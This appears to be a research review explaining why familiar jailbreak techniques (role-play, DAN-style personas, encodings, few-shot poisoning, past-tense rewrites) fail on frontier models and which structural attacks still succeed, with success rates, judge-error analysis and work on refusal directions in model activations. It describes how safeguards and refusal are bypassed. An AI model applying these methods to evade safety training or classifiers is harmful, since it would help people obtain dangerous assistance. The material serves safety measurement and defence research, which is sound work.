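# Why familiar jailbreak techniques stop working on frontier models, and how structurally different attacks are found

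## Jailbreaks, the familiar techniques and how success is counted

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI language model give help that its safeguards should block. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. Some of what they learn, such as how malware works, how frauds run or what makes a compound poisonous, could help someone do harm, so developers add safeguards to keep the models from sharing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the protections on one of the company's Claude models, uses "jailbreak" for any technique that gets past these safeguards. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours.

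### Safety training and safeguard classifiers

Safety training changes the model itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage method. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. To make these, the researchers give a model a request along with the relevant written policy, record its reasoning and answer, and discard unsafe answers. They then remove the policy from the request before training, so that the model learns to follow the policy without being shown it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones, making similar answers more likely.

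OpenAI's older scoring method rewarded a model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing, which depended entirely on reading the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues give two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The older model o3 answered the one that read like a dry specification and refused the blunter one, though answering either would have been equally dangerous. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the answer itself. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, the change made a model safer on ambiguous requests and left it about as safe as before on openly malicious ones.

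A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens traffic and blocks what it flags, regardless of what the main model would have said. Anthropic's earlier design used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply alone. This left a gap, because a reply in code words can look harmless without the prompt that set up the code. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed much of this gap with a classifier that checks the reply against the prompt while the model is still writing. To save money, a first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In the final system, the first stage is a simple probe on the main model's internal activity, so it is not a fully separate model. That system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

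The classifier threshold is a policy choice. Anthropic deliberately tunes its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, accepting some annoyance to users to gain a safety margin. When an attack fails, it is hard for an outside tester to tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked it. When an attack succeeds, it has bypassed whichever safeguards were active at the time.

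### Nine familiar techniques

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) is a Microsoft study in which a coding agent keeps rewriting its own attack program. The researchers gave the agent nine well-known techniques as starting points, which are called seed techniques.

Four of the nine techniques are framings, which put a story, role or purpose around a harmful request but leave the request itself readable. DAN-style ("Do Anything Now") prompts tell the model that it has become a different system without the usual rules. Role-play prompts give the model a character, usually a villainous or unrestrained one, and ask for the answer in that character's voice. Hypothetical prompts ask how something would be done if someone wanted to do it. Context camouflage places the request in a respectable setting, such as research, a novel or a professional duty.

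These techniques overlap. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorted jailbreaks into seven families after 48 students each spent two hours attacking an Italian model. It put role-play, respectable contexts and fiction in one family, and telling the model that it has been freed from its rules in another, so DAN-style prompts fit both. It also labelled conversations with several techniques, since attackers combine them freely.

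Two of the nine are plainly structural attacks, meaning that they change how the request is represented or how the exchange is organised. Encoding tricks rewrite the request in a code or scrambled spelling that the model can still decode. Token smuggling breaks up the incriminating words, so that they no longer reach the model whole. (A token is the chunk of text, often part of a word, in which a model takes in its input.)

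The remaining three techniques are hard to classify. Few-shot poisoning puts examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the real request, so that complying looks like the pattern to continue. The request stays readable, as in a framing, but the attack works through the layout of the exchange, so on a strict reading it is structural. Few-shot poisoning and encoding tricks are both about as familiar as role-play, so a structural attack is not necessarily new.

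Gradual escalation starts with something harmless and moves towards the target in steps. Spreading the steps over several turns changes the structure of the exchange. The judges in *AUTORISE* score one prompt and one reply at a time, so there the steps presumably have to fit inside a single message, which makes them more like a story. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, leaves turn structure out of its classification. It treats turn structure as part of delivery and labels each turn separately.

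Prompt injection is the most awkward of the three terms because it has a wider meaning elsewhere. In the Microsoft list it covers attempts to override the system prompt, which is the set of instructions an application's developer places before the conversation. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a broader weakness in which developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content, such as a web page, and rely on a boundary between the two that language models do not enforce. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works, and argue that neither category contains the other. Making a translation tool write software can be an injection without being a jailbreak, because it breaks only the tool's rules. A persona prompt sent to a model with no system prompt may be a jailbreak, but there is no instruction for it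 to override. As a seed technique, an injection can falsely claim authority in plain words, which is a framing, or imitate the formatting of a system message, which is structural.

### What goes into a success rate

Researchers compare attacks, and models, by attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = confirmed harmful answers ÷ attempts

The formula is simple, but studies fill in its parts differently. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study of three Anthropic models from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, counts every attempt. A request that goes out in six disguises enters the denominator six times, and one success among them counts as one in six. Many other studies count requests, and mark a request as broken if any of its attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the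 chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) gives an example in which p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%. After 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, even though the attack has not improved.

Published comparisons can mislead when one method gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examine an earlier paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The rival had one answer per request, while the new method had 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to a small open model, Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted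 as a success. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier evaluation had reached 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different judge, which is not clearly better than repeating the unmodified request.

Empty replies also lower a model's ASR, because they can never count as harmful. Under one of Franco's attacks, dropping unanswered attempts from the denominator raises the rate for Claude Fable 5 from 5.0% to 9.7%. Both rates are correct, but the first covers every attempt and the second only those the model replied to.

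A high success rate is also weak evidence about safety when many of the test requests are harmless or get answered without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about using adult dating apps and about how subscription sites charge among those 160 supposedly harmful requests. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests under "political activities". In the earlier evaluation, models had answered between 31% and 52% of the set with no jailbreak at all.

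### Judges and their errors

With thousands of answers to grade, the judge that decides which ones count as successful jailbreaks is usually another model, and sometimes only a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues graded the same attacks with several judges. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the content. In one batch of 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English.

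Grading the content of answers is also difficult, as the Microsoft team found. Gautam and colleagues use three judges, from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, and count a success when at least two agree. They began with StrongREJECT, a published rubric that gives a refusal zero and otherwise scores how specific and convincing the answer is, with an instruction to lean towards higher scores when unsure. A detailed, confident account of why a poison is dangerous can score well on both measures without helping anyone use it. The team replaced the rubric with one based on whether the answer gives actionable instructions or otherwise makes harm easier.

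They checked both rubrics against 1,100 human-labeled answers from three datasets. Mean precision, the share of flagged successes that the human labels confirmed, rose from 66.5% with the old rubric to 91.3% with the new one. Mean recall, the share of harmful answers that the judges caught, fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. The gain in precision was uneven, since the old rubric's precision was only 46.2% on the smallest dataset but already 89.0% on another. All three judges are also among the models under attack, so each sometimes grades its own answers, and a majority vote reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

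Franco uses a stricter test. A fast scorer flags possible successes while the attack runs, then five judges from five companies re-grade them, and four must agree. The judges confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes, depending on the campaign (one attack method against one model). The two lowest rates both belong to an attack that can retry dozens of times and stops as soon as the scorer flags a success. This is probably because each retry gives the scorer another chance to be wrong, though Franco does not test the explanation.

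The rule is also stricter than it sounds, because one of the five judges confirmed only 20.0% of the flagged answers, while the others confirmed between 58% and 67%. Whenever that judge votes no, the other four must all vote yes. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share of attempts that count as jailbreaks is 10.4% if one vote is enough, 5.8% if four are required, and 1.4% if all five are. The panel re-grades only the answers the scorer flagged, so it cannot catch jailbreaks the scorer missed.

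Misses of that kind are likely, because about a fifth of Franco's confirmed jailbreaks open with refusing, defensive or educational language and then give the harmful content anyway. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) wrapped harmful text in harmless framing without changing the text itself, which reversed the verdicts of general-purpose model judges between 57% and 100% of the time. The rate was no more than 6.7% for a purpose-built grading classifier, but the classifier lost this resistance when Gao attacked it with full access to its weights.

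Judge error does not cancel out across models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but its mistakes run in different directions, and the systems score 46% and 60%.

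The second term matters most for well-protected models. On one of the larger Microsoft datasets, the reported figures imply that even the improved rubric wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless answers. At that error rate, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would be measured at about 4%. The real distortion is presumably smaller, because flat refusals are easier to grade than the answers in that dataset, but differences of one or two percentage points between rates near zero are still not very reliable.

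A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't record how serious a success is, so an ASR gives minor and severe jailbreaks the same weight. In a follow-up on Fable 5, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with five bands, from informational to critical, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

### The pattern to be explained

Gautam and colleagues ran their agent against two groups of models, moderate-tier and frontier, defined by the strength of their safety alignment. Other studies draw the line elsewhere. The seed techniques, chiefly role-play, few-shot poisoning and hypothetical framing, were enough against the moderate-tier models. The same seeds almost always failed against the frontier models, and the attacks that then succeeded were built differently. One hid the request in a cipher, and the other put a long run of examples before it. Both look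 like larger versions of seeds that had just failed, so a simple contrast between framings and structural attacks cannot fully explain the results.

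## What theory and studies of model internals explain

A prominent account attributes successful jailbreaks to failures of safety training, regardless of what the prompt looks like. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two such failures, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They tested 30 jailbreak methods, most of them built on these two ideas, against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

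### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When a prompt puts these goals in conflict and the model complies instead of refusing, the failure is called competing objectives. For example, an attacker can add an innocent-looking instruction to begin the answer with words that would make a refusal read very strangely. The model follows the instruction, because its training penalises refusing harmless ones, and then continues from that opening. This produced harmful answers from GPT-4 on 7 of 32 requests, compared with 2 when the opening was a neutral greeting. Rules that banned the usual phrases of refusal worked on 8 requests, and the same rules reversed worked on none. The numbers are small, but each comparison changes only the part of the prompt meant to create the conflict.

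Format requirements can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that two open 8-billion-parameter models refuse less when they must answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge with a single letter.

Mismatched generalisation occurs because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model can read some inputs that it never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues wrote 32 harmful requests in a standard text encoding, GPT-4 decoded and answered 11 of them, although it had answered only one in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one of the encoded requests and could not read most of them.

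This weakness can therefore grow as models improve. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *JailMeter* when they re-ran 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, but some small models resisted better than large ones because they could not follow the more complicated attacks. A low success rate on a weak model is poor evidence of good safety training.

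The two failures often occur together. A persona prompt with a long list of rules exploits instruction-following and may also be unlike anything in the safety training. The best attack in *Jailbroken* combined several techniques of both kinds and worked on 30 of the 32 requests to GPT-4. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two-failure explanation a hypothesis and describes the reasons safeguards fail as insufficiently understood.

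### Why familiar framings should fade first

The two explanations suggest which attacks developers can block most easily. A framing leaves the harmful request readable, so developers can collect examples, pair them with refusals and train the model to refuse despite the framing. Disguised requests are harder to block because training a model to refuse requests in one code may not teach it to refuse them in another, and more capable models can read more codes and formats. Familiar framings should therefore stop working sooner than inputs unlike the training data.

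This goes further than Wei and colleagues' argument. They expected competing objectives to persist however large models became, because the conflict lies in what training optimises. On their view, developers can block a particular framing but should expect others to turn up.

Claude v1.3 fits both views. The most successful role-play prompt worked on 24 of 32 requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless question in the same role-play prompt, so it had apparently learned to reject the role-play itself as well as the harm. It was still open to other attacks. Encoded requests worked on 12 of the 32, and for every request, at least one of the 28 attacks tested succeeded. But some structural attacks also failed on Claude. A prompt with worked examples in a data format succeeded on 17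 requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude.

The more recent *Fair ASR* (2026) reports a wider gap. A template that buries the request in nested stories succeeded 56.5% of the time on a small Llama model and never on gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. On gpt-oss-120b, a template that hid the request in a cipher still succeeded 76.5% of the time, and one that hid it in program code succeeded 83.5% of the time. A single safety classifier graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

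The prediction does not hold everywhere. One-shot persuasion argues for an answer and leaves the request readable. In Franco's study of Claude models, it succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 but 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Persuasive prompts vary more than a fixed role-play template, which may make them harder to cover with training examples.

### The past tense as a test of safety training

A request can be readable and still fall outside what safety training covers. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. The rewrites contained no persona, code or elaborate story. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 57% after a single rewrite. With up to 20 rewrites per request, the rate rose to 88%, or 65% under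 a different judge. The single-rewrite result is stronger evidence because it can't be due to repeated attempts.

The future tense worked less well, with a success rate of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense reached 53%. Success also depended on the subject. For most models, the attack nearly always worked on hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on those subjects contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. If so, refusal depended partly on surface wording. How much harm the attack does is somewhat uncertain, because a general historical answer can satisfy a question about the past without helping anyone to act.

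The same study shows how developers can train a model to resist such an attack, and the side effects of doing so. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each version paired with a refusal. They then tested the model on 50 other requests and on borderline questions that it should answer.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless questions refused |
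|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix carried over to requests that the model had not seen in training, so examples of an attack can teach a model to resist that attack in general. That resistance may not extend to other attacks. The open model R2D2 was trained to resist optimised suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking text that a program searches for and adds to a request. The past-tense attack still succeeded on R2D2 98% of the time, compared with 23% for direct requests. Similarly, under one judge, suffixes developed on an older open model succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% on GPT-4o, but the past-tense attack succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that attacks a model blocks individually can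 succeed when combined.

### Reasoning about a policy before answering

Developers can also teach a model the safety rules directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced training in which a model learns the company's safety policies and reasons about them before it answers. Yuan and colleagues later described this kind of training for GPT-5. According to OpenAI, earlier training fell short because models had to answer immediately and had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples.

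In one of OpenAI's examples, which bears directly on mismatched generalisation, the reasoning model o1 receives a harmful request in a simple cipher, with an instruction not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, writes that the user seems to be tricking it, checks the request against the policy and refuses. If a model does this reliably, it converts an unfamiliar input into a familiar one before deciding whether to answer, so disguise alone no longer helps the attacker. The forecast that unusual inputs will keep working as attacks is therefore weaker for reasoning models than it was for GPT-4.

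Rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense still worked on o1-preview, a reasoning model, for 78% of requests under one judge and 50% under another. When the attack succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was about history. Many of the answers were less specific than those from earlier models, so these rates probably overstate the harm. OpenAI's input filters also blocked fewer past-tense requests than present-tense ones, on average 27% compared with 78%.

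A model can also recognise harm during its reasoning and still not refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work on poorly aligned reasoning models, many of which identified harmful prompts and showed internal signs of refusal for most of their reasoning. Those signs then dropped sharply just before the answer began.

Two later studies suggest that tense still matters, although neither repeats the original test on the best-protected chatbots of 2026. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) put 60 prompts about West African threats to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in English and Hausa and in several tenses. The models gave unsafe answers to 84.4% of past-tense prompts, 60.0% of present-tense prompts and 42.8% of future-tense prompts. This is a weak test of safeguards, because the models already gave unsafe answers to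 most present-tense prompts. Some of the topics, such as cheating in exams, are fairly mild, and another model did most of the grading. The gap is still large where the models did refuse. In English, GPT-5.1 gave safe replies to 61.7% of present-tense prompts and 16.7% of past-tense ones.

The other study, *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), tested image generators. It reports that a past-tense attack that adapts to the model's replies succeeded 83% of the time on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. A table in the paper gives a lower average of 62% across these two and an older open model, so the size of the effect is unclear.

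### A direction that tracks refusal

All of this evidence comes from prompts and answers. With access to a model's weights, researchers can also look at what happens in between. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these numbers over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, and took the difference:

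r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Arditi and colleagues tested it in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the part of the activations along r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r, the models refused harmless ones. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since both changes affected refusal, r helps cause it and is not merely correlated with it.

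A permanent version of the edit had a success rate of 79.9% on Llama 2 7B without its usual system prompt, but only 22.6% with it.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) examined how written jailbreaks change a model's activations along the direction associated with refusal. The researchers studied four attack methods, including hand-written templates and optimised suffixes, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Successful attacks shifted the activations away from refusal. When the researchers reset the activations along this direction to their average level for undisguised harmful requests, all four attacks largely stopped working. They concluded that jailbreaks share a universal mechanism.

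ReFAT uses this finding as a defence. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly removes the refusal direction while the model processes harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn to recognise harm by other signs. The training needs no examples of jailbreaks. The comparison was with the same models trained on the same requests without removing the direction. The attack success rates on Mistral-7B were as follows:

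| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 72.9% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| Rewriting by another model | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Optimised suffixes | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |

The middle column gives evidence on why familiar attacks fade. Ordinary refusal training made hand-written templates much less successful but hardly affected optimised suffixes. Gemma-7B showed the same pattern, with the success rate falling from 26.2% to 9.9% for templates and only from 61.4% to 54.7% for suffixes. Llama-3-8B already resisted the templates, and ordinary training changed little there.

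Some suffixes still worked on the Llama model retrained with ReFAT, often by pushing it to answer in another language or in heavy slang. Yu and colleagues point out that the instructions they had used to compute the refusal direction looked nothing like these attacks. So ReFAT had the same coverage problem, even though they had designed it to be independent of any particular attack.

### One mechanism or several

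Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a different conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether each attack would succeed. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

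The probes worked well on attack methods in their training data, with accuracy above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then trained the probes with one attack method left out at a time and tested them on that method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many individual results were worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety tuning, with averages between 74% and 79%. At least in models with safety training, the signs that predict one attack's success are often of little use for predicting another's.

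These signs also had some causal effect on the model's answers, even if they differ between attacks. Pushing the activations towards what the best type of probe associated with successful attacks raised the average rate of harmful compliance from 21.0% to 41.0%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 4.8%.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Yu and colleagues looked at what successful attacks have in common, while Kirch and colleagues looked for features that predict which attempts will work. Different prompts could reduce the same refusal signal in different ways. Both results are incomplete, since Yu and colleagues tested only four attack methods, and Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

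Later work suggests that refusal is more complex than a single on-off switch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although adding any of them had broadly similar effects on behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) cites research that found families of directions that can control refusal.

It may be more useful to explain jailbreaks by distinguishing between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) found that, in some layers of models from five families, the activations that mark a request as harmful point in clearly different directions from those that lead to refusal. An attack could therefore suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal intact, as expected under competing objectives. If the harm signal never appears, mismatched generalisation is the more natural explanation. Success rates alone cannot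 separate the two explanations, but measuring both signals under many attacks could help.

### From open models to closed ones

Most of the evidence from model internals comes from open models that are small and, by late 2026, old. Size is probably the lesser problem, because *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from 24 open models by ten developers, the largest with a trillion parameters. Age may not matter much either, since *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that removing refusal from newer open models was not uniformly harder than removing it from their predecessors.

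These experiments require a model's weights, so outsiders cannot run them on GPT or Claude models. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that this limited them to indirect support for their two explanations. There is some evidence that closed models also have usable internal signals, since the first stage of the Anthropic safeguard that Cunningham and colleagues described is a probe on the main model's activations. The results of Kirch and colleagues suggest that such a probe would need training on a wide range of attacks. This inference is tentative because their probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, while a safeguard only has to recognise a harmful exchange.

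Differences between developers are a larger obstacle. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) developed 40 attacks on the open gpt-oss-120b and tried them unchanged on closed models. When a score of at least four out of five counts as a success, the attacks worked 70% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rates for two Claude models were far lower, at 15.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 17.5% for the larger Opus 4.7. When only a score of five counts, the four rates fall to between 5.0% and 22.5%, with the Claude models still lowest. The similar results for the two Claude models suggest that the method of safety training matters more here than size. Tests on an open model may therefore predict an attack's success much better for some companies' systems than for others'.

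The general account of uneven coverage probably applies to closed models, because prompt-based tests on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude found the same pattern. The internal studies are much less useful for predicting which attack will work on a particular product, because they describe a model running alone, whereas a deployed system may also have a safeguard classifier.

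## The same attacks tried on weaker and stronger models

If familiar attacks stop working because of something in the stronger models, the same prompts should succeed on weaker models and fail on stronger ones. Alongside their own agent's attacks, Gautam and colleagues sent published prompt collections to 11 models without adapting any prompt to its target. The table gives the success rates for three of these collections. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, WildJailbreak contains prompts built from tactics that people have tried on real chatbots, and JBDistill-Bench is a selection of effective prompts from earlier attacks.

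| Model | AdvBench | WildJailbreak | JBDistill-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6% | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 44.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.2% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.0% | 33.4% | 41.6% |
| Grok 4 | 6.5% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.2% | 11.8% | 24.6% |
| o4-mini | 0.0% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
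| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to any of the plain requests in AdvBench, but the disguised requests in WildJailbreak succeeded 36.8% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 0.8% on GPT-5.2. The newer model's advantage is therefore in how it handles disguised requests. Judge errors make the smallest rates unreliable, but they could not produce a gap of 36 percentage points.

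OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in the same week of April 2025, but the WildJailbreak prompts worked more than six times as often on GPT-4.1, so age alone does not explain the gap. Unlike GPT-4.1, o4-mini reasons before it answers. The result fits OpenAI's account of why reasoning helps, though the two models also differ in other ways. The results also don't all fit a single scale from weak to strong, since Grok 4 resisted JBDistill-Bench better than Kimi-K2.5 did but resisted WildJailbreak much worse.

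The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the "frontier" label already means strong safety alignment. So the size of the gap between weaker and stronger models is more informative than its existence.

### Old attacks rebuilt for newer models

Prompt collections test particular wordings, but Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, tested the methods behind them. They had coding agents rebuild 30 attacks as working programs from papers dated between October 2023 and December 2025. To check the programs, they first ran each one under conditions as close as possible to those in the original paper. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, but some were higher and others lower, so the differences almost cancelled out. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same requests and judge. Some attacks rewrite their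 prompts in response to the model's replies, so the prompts may differ between models even though the method is the same.

The attacks' average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o, but only 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on the open model gpt-oss-120b. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, even the least successful attack worked half the time. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never worked, while the best one succeeded 94% of the time. One of the six was a template that nests the request inside several layers of story, which had reached 42% on GPT-4 in the check against its original paper. Another was an adaptive tree search that had reached 86% on GPT-4o, so an attack can fail even if it adapts to the model's replies.

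Success rates on gpt-oss-120b also varied widely around the average. Half of the attacks never worked, but one that makes the model reconstruct the request in several steps succeeded 82% of the time, and one that presents the request as part of a crime report succeeded 51.1% of the time.

The two newer OpenAI models also differed sharply on attacks that put the request into a structured format, such as code or a specification. These succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants may be more exposed because they have to handle structured requests reliably. Only three of the 30 attacks fall into this category, so the averages depend heavily on each one. In *Fair ASR*, by contrast, hiding requests in program code usually worked on gpt-oss-120b. The studies used different judges, but a disagreement this large suggests that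 attacks with the same label can be very different.

Part of the apparent decline since the original papers comes from stricter grading. When Huang and colleagues re-ran older attacks, several scored far below their published rates. Most of these attacks restate the request, break it into parts or keep optimising it, and the prompt drifts from the original question. The model then answers willingly but doesn't provide what the attacker wanted, which Huang and colleagues did not count as a success.

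Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that role-play was still among the most effective attacks. Researchers at MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first plainly and then with known jailbreaks applied. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes of wording each produced unsafe answers between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

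These averages combine small and large models, which responded very differently. Under attack, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models but by only 7.57 points on average across all eight, which implies almost no average change for the five larger ones. Three of those, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. The rate for role-play is an average over all eight models, so most of its success may have come from the small ones. Small models may also have failed to decode some of the encoded requests, which would make encodings look weaker than they are.

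Another problem is that the judge, when checked against human labels, wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those rates, even a perfectly safe model would have scored about 37.9% on the benchmark, but the average for every attack category was lower. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than in the check, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to grade. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results.

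### Fixed templates and fresh framings on Claude models

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is the most detailed comparison of old and new wording on strong models. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of attack, starting from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety.

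Static templates apply the same transformation to every request. Franco used six: encoding the request, scrambling its characters, splitting it into pieces, putting examples before it, adding a DAN-style persona, and asking for an encyclopedia article. In one-shot persuasion, an attacker model writes a new justification for each request, using appeals to authority, role-play or hypotheticals, but doesn't receive the reply. In iterative refinement, the attacker model uses each refusal to rewrite the prompt. Tree search develops several candidate prompts at once, drops the weak ones and rewrites the rest.

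| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The figures for iterative refinement are less comparable than the rest because neither campaign covered all the requests. A software error stopped the Fable 5 run after 27 of the 55 subcategories.

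Counting every attempt exaggerates how badly templates fail, because each request counts six times for templates but only once for a tree search, however many prompts the search tries. The share of requests each family broke is a fairer measure. Templates succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests (1.0%), compared with 3.0% for a single persuasive rewrite. On Fable 5, templates broke at most 0.2% and the rewrite broke 0.4%, so a new framing without feedback was not much better than the templates on that model.

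Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of a nested-story template and a rewriting-based attack on three open models. In Franco's study, though, the gap between templates and tree search is so large that counting requests instead would not eliminate it.

Unlike one-shot persuasion, tree search tries several prompts and can respond to the model's replies. Franco's results suggest that trying several prompts matters a good deal, because just over half of tree search's successes against each Fable model came at the first step, before much rewriting.

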